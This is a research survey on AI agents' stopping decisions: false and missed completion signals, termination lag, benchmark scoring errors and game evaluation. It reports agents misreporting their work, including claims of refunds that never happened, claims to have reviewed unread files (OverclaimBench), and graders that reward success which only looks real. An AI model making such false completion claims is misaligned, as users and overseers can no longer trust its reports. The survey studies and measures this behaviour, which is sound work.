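Agents sometimes complete every step of a task except the last. One participant in *Are We There Yet?* asked the agent to save a Word file as a PDF. The agent opened the export option and selected PDF but never clicked Save. No PDF existed, so any DONE at that point would have been false. Lee and Choi describe a similar case in which an agent wrote an email and proposed DONE before sending it.

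In other cases, the agent completes the action but the screen doesn't show the result. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 was supposed to append the approved purchases to a workbook, but it edited the file's XML directly and overwrote a protected row. An agent that works this way doesn't see the spreadsheet as a user would unless it opens the file afterwards. Agents that work through text and database calls have the same problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database has no record of either.

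Finally, an agent may treat finishing its plan as reaching the goal. In the reimbursement task in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent reads the rules on account codes, compares the claim with bank charges and submits the report. Submitting is the last step in any sensible plan for this task, but the report can still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents, and the agent doesn't go back to check.

When an agent falsely claims success, it has often already received evidence of the failure. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which general-purpose agents operate robots, found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. In a separate analysis of 23 tasks, a fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The share may well be lower on a computer, where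 a missing file is harder to see than a dropped cup in a robot scene.

An agent that loses track of a requirement or omits the final click typically declares DONE prematurely, because it never attempted a required step. A stale click or a faulty file edit produces a DONE that is false but not premature. The cause may also lie outside this sequence. Chen and colleagues could not rule out that agents in VIGIL claimed success as a default way to end the episode, even after making no progress.

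None of these studies fully breaks down false DONEs by cause. *Are We There Yet?* comes closest, reporting termination failures in 19.1% of partially completed attempts, but that category also includes agents that failed to stop, and the paper doesn't count missed final clicks separately.

### More steps, more false DONEs

Lee and Choi ran two small open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and OpenCUA-7B, on OSWorld with step budgets of 15, 50 and 100. They sorted the runs into successes, repetitive loops, false claims of success, runs that used up the budget without looping, and other failures.

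With a budget of 15 steps, many runs used up all their steps without looping. With 50 or 100 steps, few did, and more ended in a false DONE. Raising the budget from 50 to 100 steps hardly changed the success rate, which went from 35.3% to 35.4% for Qwen and from 27.2% to 26.1% for OpenCUA. These differences are within the variation between repeated runs.

The paper gives exact counts for each model at one budget. They are averages over repeated runs of 361 tasks.

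| | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 50 steps | OpenCUA-7B, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 35.3% | 26.1% |
| Runs that used up the budget | 135 | 19 |
| False DONEs | 97 | 241 |
| False DONEs as a share of all runs | 27% | 67% |

Even if every successful run ended with a DONE, only about 57% of Qwen's DONEs and 28% of OpenCUA's would have been correct. The two models fail differently because Qwen gets stuck more. It repeated its previous action in 29.8% of its steps, compared with 7.1% for OpenCUA. As a result, Qwen often loops until its budget runs out, while OpenCUA nearly always declares the task finished.

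A budget of 15 steps cuts off many runs before the agent has judged whether the task is complete, and some of those runs would have ended in a false DONE if they had continued. These results therefore don't show that extra steps make an agent's judgment worse. They do mean that a false DONE rate measured with a small budget will be too low for an agent with no step limit. Lee and Choi call these false DONEs premature, but their counts don't separate runs that skipped a step from runs that attempted every step and got something wrong.

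### Rates for larger models

*OSWorld 2.0* reports how many tasks the agents completed but not how many false DONEs they issued. Its step counts still give a minimum for how many failed runs ended before the step budget ran out. Claude Opus 4.8, in its best configuration, used an average of 103 steps per task out of a possible 500. At most 103/500, or about 21%, of its runs could have used all 500 steps, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 103. The agent failed 79.4% of its tasks, so at least 58% of all its runs, or nearly three-quarters of the failed ones, failed before reaching the step limit.

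By the same calculation, at least 67% of all runs and 78% of the failed ones ended early for GPT-5.5, which averaged 95 steps and completed 13.0% of the tasks. Its score was also about the same with budgets of 150, 300 and 500 steps, as expected of an agent that stops on its own. Some of these early endings may have been admissions of failure or technical faults, so the figures are not rates of false DONE. But they show that a shortage of steps was not the main reason for failure.

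Advani counted false claims directly, in 9,876 customer-service conversations from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents looked up and changed records by calling tools, and a program checked each run by comparing the final database with the required one. Advani then used word patterns to sort the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs into false claims of success, admissions of failure and unclear cases. Human reviewers checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5%.

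| Setting | Failed runs that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|
| Desktop, OpenCUA-7B, 100 steps (Lee and Choi) | about 90% |
| Robot control, Claude Code (*RUIBench*) | 82.1% |
| Robot control, Codex (*RUIBench*) | 70.9% |
| Retail customer service (Advani) | 47% |
| Airline customer service (Advani) | 45% |
| Desktop, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 50 steps (Lee and Choi) | about 42% |
| Telecom customer service (Advani) | 3% |

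The telecom setting stands out because agents admitted failure in 79% of the failed runs. The simulated customer there can check the state independently of the agent and report, for example, that the phone still has no signal. Advani suggests that this check discourages false claims, but notes that one such setting is not enough to establish the cause. Telecom tasks, such as troubleshooting a device, also differ from refunds in other ways.

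### Impossible and contradictory instructions

For some instructions, DONE is never correct, and the agent should stop and report the problem instead. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* tests whether agents do this on phone screens, using a benchmark called ConflictGUI. Language models rewrote ordinary instructions from three existing datasets so that each contained exactly one conflict, and two annotators checked every rewritten instruction.

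The result is 2,364 ordinary instructions and 2,296 conflicting ones. About half of the conflicting instructions contradict themselves, such as a request to click the delete button to save a file. The rest contradict the screen, such as a request to click the red button when all the buttons are blue. The agent sees one screen and chooses one action. For a conflicting instruction, the only correct action is to terminate with the status "failure".

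Agents that handled about three-quarters of the ordinary instructions almost never stopped when an instruction contained a conflict. GPT-5 stopped for 4.4% of the instructions that contradicted themselves and 1.1% of those that contradicted the screen. In roughly three-quarters of the conflict cases, it performed the type of action the original, unaltered instruction had called for. For example, an agent told to click the back arrow to reply to an email may simply click the back arrow. In other cases, the agent mentions the conflict in its reasoning but acts anyway.

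The paper's remedy, ConflictGuard, first prompts the agent to check the instruction against common sense and the screen. It then changes the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer. Neither step requires retraining the model.

To prepare this step, the researchers ran pairs of ordinary and conflicting instructions through the model and recorded the activations just before it began to write its action. For each of the two kinds of conflict, they extracted the main direction *d* along which the activations within a pair differ. They also extracted a direction *v* that leads from responses that act to responses that terminate. During use, the method compares the current activation *h* with both conflict directions:

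*m* = 1 if cos(*h*, *d*<sub>1</sub>) > *θ*<sub>1</sub> or cos(*h*, *d*<sub>2</sub>) > *θ*<sub>2</sub>, and 0 otherwise;

*h*′ = *h* + *mαv*.

Here *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are thresholds and *α* sets the strength of the push towards terminating. If neither comparison exceeds its threshold, *m* is 0 and the model runs unchanged. The table shows how often the agents chose the correct action.

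| Model | Help given | Ordinary instructions | Self-contradictory | Contradicted by the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompt | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
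| Qwen3-VL-32B | Prompt and steering | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

The steering requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not apply it to GPT-5 or Claude. The condition *m* is essential, because when they steered the agents on every instruction, success on ordinary instructions fell from 70.8% to 46.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 76.8% to 29.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The agents stopped when they should have acted.

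Prompting alone had a large effect on GPT-5 without hurting its ordinary work, which suggests that it could often detect the conflict but didn't look for one unprompted. However, the agent in this test is told to look for a conflict immediately before a single decision. In a longer run, the conflict may appear only after several steps, such as when the agent reaches a page and the requested item isn't there. The researchers tried 50 such tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B. It ended 2% of them correctly without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with the full method.

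An agent that fails this test typically clicks something, which leads to a false DONE only if the agent carries on to the end and reports success. Agents can also wrongly report that a task is impossible. In *Are We There Yet?*, an agent could not find Word's custom margin settings and reported that no such option existed. A method that makes agents readier to declare a task impossible could lead to more of these false reports, and ConflictGUI's ordinary instructions would reveal only those based on a single screen.

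In a middle case, the task is possible but the agent needs something that only the user can supply. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the agent has to complete an application for a DS-2019, a US exchange-visitor form, but some of the financial evidence is missing. The agent can ask a simulated user for it. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application instead.

### When the hidden check is wrong

Mistakes in the hidden check can cause a correct DONE to be scored as false. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models from different companies reviewed every run. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

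The audit found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the check rejected it. In the other seven, the task was broken, for example because a search engine no longer worked or a virtual machine had no battery charge for the agent to read.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
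| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

Only the 16 rejections of correct work could mean that a DONE counted as false was actually correct. If a task is broken and the agent claims to have completed it, the claim is still false. In OSWorld, rejections of correct work account for 8 of the 57 audited failures (14%).

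In the first section's constructed example of 100 runs, this would mean that five or six of the 40 runs scored as failures had actually succeeded. If these were spread evenly over the failures, about four of the 30 false DONEs would be correct, and precision would rise from 62.5% to about 68%. If all of them had ended in a DONE, precision would be close to 70%. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, since an agent that has completed its task usually issues a DONE. Under either assumption, most of the 30 false DONEs would still be false.

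The size of the correction is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and on the 104 runs that all four reviewers checked, their individual rates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Other work also indicates that the problem is real, at least for OSWorld. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that explores the machine after a run. Its verdicts contradicted OSWorld's labels in 57 recorded runs, and a separate adjudicator agreed with the verifier in 37 of them.

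*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) traces many of OSWorld-Verified's wrong rejections to tasks with several valid solutions or ambiguous instructions. In one case, the agent added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

Scoring a failed run as a success would hide a false DONE. Dong and colleagues did not audit any runs scored as successes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* checked such runs by hand for OSWorld-Verified and found no wrong passes in its setting, although Epoch AI's review had identified checks that are too lenient, such as the one for zooming out on a spreadsheet. Human labels can also be too generous. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 apparent successes from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs labelled by people as successes or failures, and rejected eight. In one, the agent had to open an item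 whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a mattress listing with a screenshot from a phone.

In the audit, Dong and colleagues also sorted the 122 genuine failures by cause and attributed only eight (6.6%) to stopping too early. They recorded only the earliest error that made a run fail, which may explain why this share is lower than the rates above. For example, a run in which the agent misread the instruction, did the wrong thing and then issued DONE counts as a planning error. In the largest group, with 36 runs, the agent repeated an action without noticing that it had no effect.

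### False accounts of the work done

An agent can also misreport what it did, which is a different error from a false DONE. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this with OverclaimBench, a benchmark in which coding agents must review all the files in a folder, for example in a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The files fit into the model's context together, so the agent could read them all.

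The benchmark compares the agent's final report with the log of its actions. It counts a file as touched if the model received at least one line that occurs only in that file, a very lenient standard. Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the untouched files.

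| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs with a false claim | Incomplete runs with the gap unmentioned | Incomplete runs with an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

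A DONE is false if the task isn't complete, while an overclaim is a report that the agent's own record contradicts. If an agent clicks Save and truthfully reports the click, but the file wasn't saved because the disk was full, its DONE is false and it hasn't overclaimed. An agent that reads half the files, happens to find every defect and says it read all the files has overclaimed, even though its list of defects is correct. An agent that stops halfway through and says so has finished early but reported honestly.

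To avoid a false DONE, the agent may need to look at something it hasn't yet seen, whereas to avoid an overclaim it only has to check its own history. That history is already in its context, so lagging screenshots and hidden files can't explain overclaims.

Overclaims often accompanied poor results. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and runs that made an explicit false claim missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

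These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and made the folders large and deeply nested partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both track this problem in their system cards, the safety reports released with their models. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

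### Whether training teaches agents to stop early

OSWorld always gives a score of zero for answering FAIL on a feasible task. An agent trained on this score would never gain from admitting failure on such a task, and would lose by it whenever the machine happened to be in the right state, so the score could favour false claims of success over honest admissions of failure. But it gives the agent no reason to stop early, because further steps might still repair the result. To encourage early stopping, training would have to add something else, such as a penalty for each step, a short limit on run length, or a grader that a convincing report can satisfy.

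Smyth and colleagues cite evidence for the last two. In controlled studies, agents trained on short runs stopped prematurely even when they had more steps available. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. There is no version of GPT-5.6 without this training to compare them with, so the result doesn't show that the training failed.

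Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a faulty grader. If the training tasks are easy enough, the agent always does the work it reports, so the reward never distinguishes finishing from claiming to have finished. The difference appears only later, on tasks where the work is long or tedious but claiming to have done it still takes little effort. They did not test either explanation.

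Some evidence suggests that training has taught phone agents to act rather than to stop. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, AgentCPM-GUI, a model specialised for operating interfaces, had the highest score on ordinary instructions, at 84.2%. It stopped for fewer than 1% of the conflicting instructions, with or without the prompt that helped GPT-5 so much. The paper suggests that training specialised agents to predict executable actions may make them harder to steer towards termination. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of training.

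## Missed DONE: carrying on after the goal has been reached

An agent that tends to act rather than stop can also make the mistake of carrying on after it has reached the goal.

### How an agent passes its goal

An agent may not recognise the change it has just made. Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, gave phone agents tasks such as turning on Bluetooth. OS-Atlas, a small model trained to operate interfaces, could tap the switch, fail to notice that the task was complete, and keep tapping, which turned Bluetooth off and on. If Bluetooth was off at the start, a check of the final state passes only after an odd number of taps.

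OS-Atlas keeps no memory of earlier steps, which may explain part of this. Guo and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-7B-SFT, which is built on the same base model but sees the previous five screenshots. When they split compound tasks into simple ones by hand, UI-TARS's success rate rose from 11% to 60%, while OS-Atlas's rose only from 3% to 6%. They attribute OS-Atlas's result to the model often failing to stop or move on after completing a subtask. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

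Guo and colleagues call this behaviour over-execution, but their term is broader than missed DONE. It also covers agents that invent missing information and carry on, or that keep clicking when they should stop to calculate.

In other cases, the agent repeats an action even though the change is clearly visible. The agent in *Are We There Yet?* kept adding Excel sheets, although a new tab appeared with every click. But a workbook with four sheets looks as normal as one with three, so the agent has to remember how many there were at the start.

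Sometimes the screen doesn't change when the task is completed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines models that decide from recordings whether a phone agent succeeded. One reason these judges reject successful runs is an "invisible state change", such as when an item is deleted from a database but no screenshot shows it. The agent works from similar screens, so it probably has the same difficulty. If it repeats the deletion to be safe, it may remove a second item.

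Finally, an agent may have good reason to think it has finished but keep looking for confirmation. It reopens the file, reads the settings page again or runs another test. Coding agents spend most of their extra steps this way.

### How often agents miss DONE on desktops and phones

*Are We There Yet?* reports termination failures in 410 of 2,148 partially completed attempts (76 of 431 for GPT-5). This count combines early stops, late stops and loops, so it doesn't give a rate of missed DONEs. It also excludes attempts that the annotators scored as successes, so it may leave out agents that finished the task and then wasted steps.

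Separate categories, like those in *Diagnosing with Insights*, would not remove all the ambiguity, because the Excel agent both kept going after the task was complete and repeated an action.

The share of runs that exhaust their step budget is no better as a measure of missed DONE, because it includes runs that never reached the goal. On Guo and colleagues' 50 tasks in local phone apps, OS-Atlas ran out of steps in 72% of runs and UI-TARS in 84%. Failed runs tend to be long whatever the cause. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), failed runs of the small model EvoCUA-8B were on average 2.8 times as long as successful ones.

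*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts missed DONEs directly. The benchmark has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese phone apps and allows the agent three times as many steps as a person needs. A set of rules checks whether the required screen elements and actions occurred during the run. If they did but the agent never issued its "Complete" action, the run counts as an "overdue termination".

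The table covers the 310 basic tasks. The last two columns, calculated from the others, correspond to precision and recall. In the remaining runs, the agent neither reached the goal nor issued a DONE.

| Agent | Correct DONE | False DONE | Missed DONE | DONEs that were right | Reached goals signalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 61.0% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 78% | 96% |
| UI-TARS | 46.8% | 18.4% | 7.4% | 72% | 86% |
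| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5% | 53.5% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| M3A | 40.6% | 31.3% | 1.6% | 57% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.6% | 39.7% | 2.9% | 44% | 92% |
| T3A | 21.6% | 73.9% | 0% | 23% | 100% |

UI-TARS failed to signal DONE for about one in seven of the goals it reached. Mobile-Agent-V2 missed none because it issued DONE on every task, but more than half of those DONEs were false. UI-TARS-1.5 did better than its predecessor on both errors, so reducing one does not have to increase the other. Across all the task sets, each agent had far more false DONEs than missed ones. These agents are older and mostly small, so current models may behave differently.

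The count of overdue runs includes only agents that hit the step limit, so an agent that reaches the goal at step 5 and issues DONE at step 14 of 15 counts as an ordinary success. The count may also be too high, because the rules match actions anywhere in the run and may credit an agent that completed the task and later undid it.

Earlier phone benchmarks defined similar measures. *SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) flags a run as overdue if it succeeded but hit the step limit. *MobileAgentBench* (2024) divides the number of late stops by the number of successful tasks. It calls a late stop a false positive and an early stop a false negative, which reverses the usual labels if DONE is the positive signal.

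### Harmless steps, costly steps and steps that undo the result

Suppose an agent has added the one sheet that the user asked for. Scrolling through the workbook once before issuing DONE does no harm. Scrolling thirty times makes the user wait longer and pay for thirty more model calls, and adding another sheet makes the result wrong.

A benchmark that scores only the final state gives full marks in the first two cases. It does penalise the third, but the run then looks the same as one in which the agent never created the right workbook. (VIGIL's gap has the same blind spot for agents that reach a target and then drift away.)

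Some phone benchmarks, including *SPA-Bench*, therefore also report how many steps the agent took compared with a person. This ratio shows wasted steps, but not whether the agent took them before or after reaching the goal.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, mapped the screens of ten phone apps as a graph, with an arrow for each action that leads from one screen to another. They used video to place every step of a run on this graph, and could then label each step as progress, a deviation from any valid route, a recovery or a step that changed nothing.

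Of 1,294 successful runs by eleven models, 663 (51.2%) contained at least one deviation or loop. In 126 of the successful runs, the agent looped without ever leaving a valid route. A success score alone is therefore poor evidence of a clean run. The 51.2% figure is not a rate of late stopping, because the deviations and loops could occur at any point in a run.

Checking whether a task is done carries some risk for an agent that works through a graphical interface. To confirm a setting, a phone agent has to tap its way back to the settings page, where it could change the setting again by accident, whereas a programmer can read a file without changing it. Zhang and colleagues kept payments, orders and account changes out of their tasks because the agents used real apps. Outside a benchmark, a repeated tap could place a second order.

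### Termination lag in coding agents

The best measurements of late stopping come from coding agents, because researchers can save the files an agent has changed after each step and test them later. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) used tasks from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent reads a description of a fault in a real software project and writes a patch to fix it. The researchers saved the patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each distinct version. The agent received no feedback from these tests, so they did not affect when it stopped.

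Let *F* be the first step at which the patch passes the hidden tests and *S* the step at which the agent stops. The termination lag is

TL = *S* − *F*,

and the normalised termination lag, the share of the run that comes after the first correct patch, is

NTL = (*S* − *F*)/*S*.

If an agent writes a correct patch at step 30 and stops at step 48, its lag is 18 steps and its normalised lag is 18/48, or 37.5%. An agent that writes the same patch at step 30 and submits it at step 31 gets the same benchmark score, but its lag is one step and its normalised lag is about 3%.

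In its core settings, the study tests two open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified (Python projects) and SWE-bench Multilingual (nine languages). The step and lag figures are medians over solved runs.

| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| First correct patch (step) | 30 | 34 | 38 | 50 |
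| Final step | 48 | 54 | 95 | 108 |
| Termination lag (steps) | 16 | 18 | 57 | 56 |
| Normalised lag | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Runs with a correct patch that ended broken | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the lag need not equal the final step minus the first correct one.)

The agents therefore continued working for a median of 35% to 60% of each solved run after the first correct patch. Two commercial models had similar percentages on Verified, but their runs were shorter. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median lag of 10 steps (54% of the run), and GPT-6 Luna had a median lag of 6 steps (36%). The percentage alone can mislead, because 54% is 10 steps for Haiku but 56 steps for Laguna on Multilingual.

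Few of these runs were missed DONEs, since only 1% to 4% of the solved runs in each setting reached the step or context limit. In nearly all the others, the agent stopped by itself, but late.

After the first correct patch, the agents spent 48% to 63% of their steps on verification, which included running existing tests, writing and running new ones, and building the project. They spent another 15% to 29% on exploration, such as searching the code or reviewing their own changes. They rarely edited the source code again (2% to 6% of steps), except for Seed-OSS-36B, which did so in 19% of its steps on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

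These late steps may cost more than early ones. In the core settings, the model's input text per step grew by 28% to 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run.

Of the runs that reached a correct patch, most kept it to the end, but in 1% to 8% the agent broke it with later edits and never repaired it. In others, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. Among Laguna's runs on Multilingual that reached a correct patch, the agent broke and then repaired it in 31% and left it broken in 8%.

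Stopping at the first correct patch would have raised Laguna's success rate there from 48% to about 52%, and Qwen3-Coder's on Verified by well under one percentage point. For these agents, stopping on time would mainly lower cost.

"Correct" here means the patch passes the benchmark's tests. An agent that keeps checking may find a defect those tests don't cover, and the study would count that useful work as lag.

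### Coding agents that never call finish

An earlier benchmark, *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), used longer tasks, in which agents more often failed to finish at all. The agent receives a document of about 19,000 tokens, has to build a complete Python library in an empty folder, and ends the run by calling a finish tool. A run counts as an "early termination" if the agent calls finish within 100 turns, and as a "non-finish" if it never does, because it waits for a user who isn't there or the session times out.

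| Model | Early termination | Non-finish | Libraries that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 1 of 104 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 1 of 104 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 5 of 104 |

Ending a task without calling finish counts as a missed DONE only if the library works. GPT-5 ended about 88 of its 104 tasks this way, but only one of its libraries passed every test, so at most one of the 88 was a missed DONE. In the rest, it stopped partway, often to ask whether it should proceed.

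The paper describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the most robust of these agents because it nearly always kept working until it called finish. It passed 37% of the tests on average, much more than the others. But it called finish on about 102 tasks and fully passed at most five of them, so if the goal is a library that passes every test, at least 97 of its finish calls were false DONEs.

### What a stopping rule has to weigh

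The lag figures depend on test results that the agent never sees. At step 30, the agent in the example has a patch that may or may not be right, and it has to do some checking to find out.

In the study's runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit to the source code was already correct 82% of the time for Qwen3-Coder on Verified, but only 48% of the time for Laguna on Multilingual. If the agents had always submitted their first edit, Qwen3-Coder's success rate would have fallen from 43.8% to about 36%, and Laguna's from 48% to about 25%.

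A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the goal condition already holds. One more round of checking turns a wrong result into a right one with probability *r*, spoils a right result with probability *b*, and costs *c*. If a right result is worth *V* more than a wrong one, another round pays when

*V*[(1 − *p*)*r* − *pb*] > *c*.

If *r* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.02 (invented values), the bracket is 0.068 at *p* = 0.6, so another round is worth up to 6.8% of *V*. At *p* = 0.95 the bracket is −0.009, and the agent should stop even if checking uses no resources. The model covers only one more round, and a real agent would have to estimate all of these quantities.

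The balance also depends on the setting. In coding, *b* is small as long as the agent only reads files and runs tests. On a phone or desktop, *b* is likely to be larger because checking takes clicks, and *r* is lower if the screen doesn't show what the program has saved. If a completion gate requires too much evidence, runs that would have ended in a false DONE can exhaust their budgets instead.

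Even a good estimate of *p* helps only if the agent acts on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small models that queried sources that sometimes returned useless results. The models recognised these results as useless but kept querying. Giving them a running count of the failures, or an explicit rule for when to stop, made little difference, although Llama-3.1-8B partly followed the rule.

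The paper's remedy is to let software decide when the model should stop. The software reads the model's judgments, counts consecutive useless results and enforces a stop at a set number. A similar counter could end a task after several consecutive checks have found no fault. The study did not try this, and the researchers chose their threshold for simulated sources that recovered after at most three failures.

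I found no published measurement of termination lag in desktop or phone agents. The closest substitute is Wu and colleagues' count of overdue runs. To measure lag on OSWorld, an evaluator would have to run the hidden check after every step. Some checks first save the open files, which could do part of the agent's work for it, so the evaluator would need to run them on a copy of the machine.

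## Games: who decides that the goal has been reached

Some game benchmarks already run the hidden check after every step, because a program can read the score, the level or the player's position at any time. But they end the run as soon as the check passes, so the agent never has to notice that it has finished.

Game benchmarks differ in how much they let the agent decide whether a goal has been reached. Some don't let it decide at all. Others let it judge whether it has reached each subgoal but use a hidden check for the final goal. A few also let it declare the whole game finished, as agents do with desktop tasks.

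### When the benchmark ends the run

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests multimodal models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including 2048, Minesweeper, Pac-Man and Wolfenstein 3D. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and returns one action, and the game pauses while the model works. Code in each game sends an evaluator the variables relevant to the task, such as the score, the player's coordinates or the remaining lives. There are 233 of these variables, about seven per game.

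After every action, the evaluator checks whether the agent has reached the target and measures its progress from the starting score on a scale from 0 to 1. The run ends when the agent reaches the target, when a task-specific rule applies, or when the steps run out. If the agent loses all its lives, the game restarts with the steps that remain, and the agent keeps credit for its best progress. The agent can click, type, wait or make moves such as jumping, but it has no DONE action.

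Ouyang and colleagues chose this design to avoid errors from text recognition and from models used as judges. The success rate is not comparable with one that requires a correct DONE. In the first section's constructed example, GameWorld's rule would count all 60 runs that reached the goal as successes. This includes any in which the agent would later have spoiled its result, because the run would end before that happened. The 30 runs that ended in a false DONE would continue, and some might still reach the goal. The measure is therefore closer to the oracle success rate in navigation.

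Some of these games also have no natural end. In Chrome Dino, the dinosaur runs until it hits an obstacle, so only the task's target defines success. An agent that had to decide when to stop would need to keep comparing the score on the screen with the target.

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) used a similar arrangement for ten commercial games from the 1990s, but its software compared each frame with pictures of known checkpoints from walkthrough videos instead of reading game variables. The software had no rule for recognising a hopeless run, so the researchers ended such runs by hand, for example when the screen had not changed for more than 100 steps or when the agent had spent $30 (about 2,000 steps) without reaching a new checkpoint. The agents had no action for declaring success or giving up.

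### How GameBoyWorlds judges subgoals

In *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a hidden check also determines whether an agent has completed each of 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games. The tasks include speaking to a particular character in Pokémon and unlocking a car door in the detective game Deja Vu. To build each check, one of the researchers completed the task and saved a picture of the part of the screen that shows success. A task counts as complete as soon as any frame matches that picture almost exactly. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks.

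This method works only if success always produces a distinctive screen. Ashok and colleagues therefore left out tasks whose result appears only if the player later opens a certain menu, or never appears at all. An agent would probably find the completion of these tasks hardest to judge, as with the phone tasks in which no screenshot shows that an item is gone.

The agent has to judge its own progress toward the final goal. One model acts as both a supervisor, which plans and judges, and an executor, which presses buttons. The two roles share a limit of 75 steps, but only the executor's responses count toward it.

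1. The supervisor looks at the first screen and writes an ordered list of subgoals. Each must end in a condition that the player can see, such as an open menu.
2. The executor receives one subgoal, without the rest of the plan, and has up to five steps to achieve it. After each action, the model compares the screens before and after it and decides whether the subgoal is complete. If so, the attempt ends. This amounts to a DONE for the subgoal.
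3. The supervisor makes its own judgment. It summarises the frames of the attempt in segments of up to eight, then reads the summaries together with the current screen.
4. If it accepts the subgoal, it hands over the next one. If it doesn't, it checks whether the attempt has undone an earlier subgoal, considers whether the plan itself is at fault, and otherwise writes a hint for another attempt. After three failed attempts, it moves on anyway.
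5. For the last subgoal, the executor receives the original task and may not declare it complete. Only the hidden check or the end of the budget can stop the run.

In the judge's prompt, Ashok and colleagues warn that a player may be wrong when it declares itself finished, and instruct the judge to "judge the screen, not the claim". They add that if the judge accepts an unfinished subgoal, the plan continues from an unexpected state, and if it rejects a finished one, steps are wasted on repeated work. These errors are equivalent to a false and a missed DONE for a single subgoal.

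The two errors are not equally serious. Suppose the executor achieves a subgoal on its first attempt and the judge wrongly rejects it. The supervisor allows two more attempts, which cost up to ten of the 75 steps, and then moves on. (Rewriting the plan restarts the count, and the extra button presses may undo the result.)

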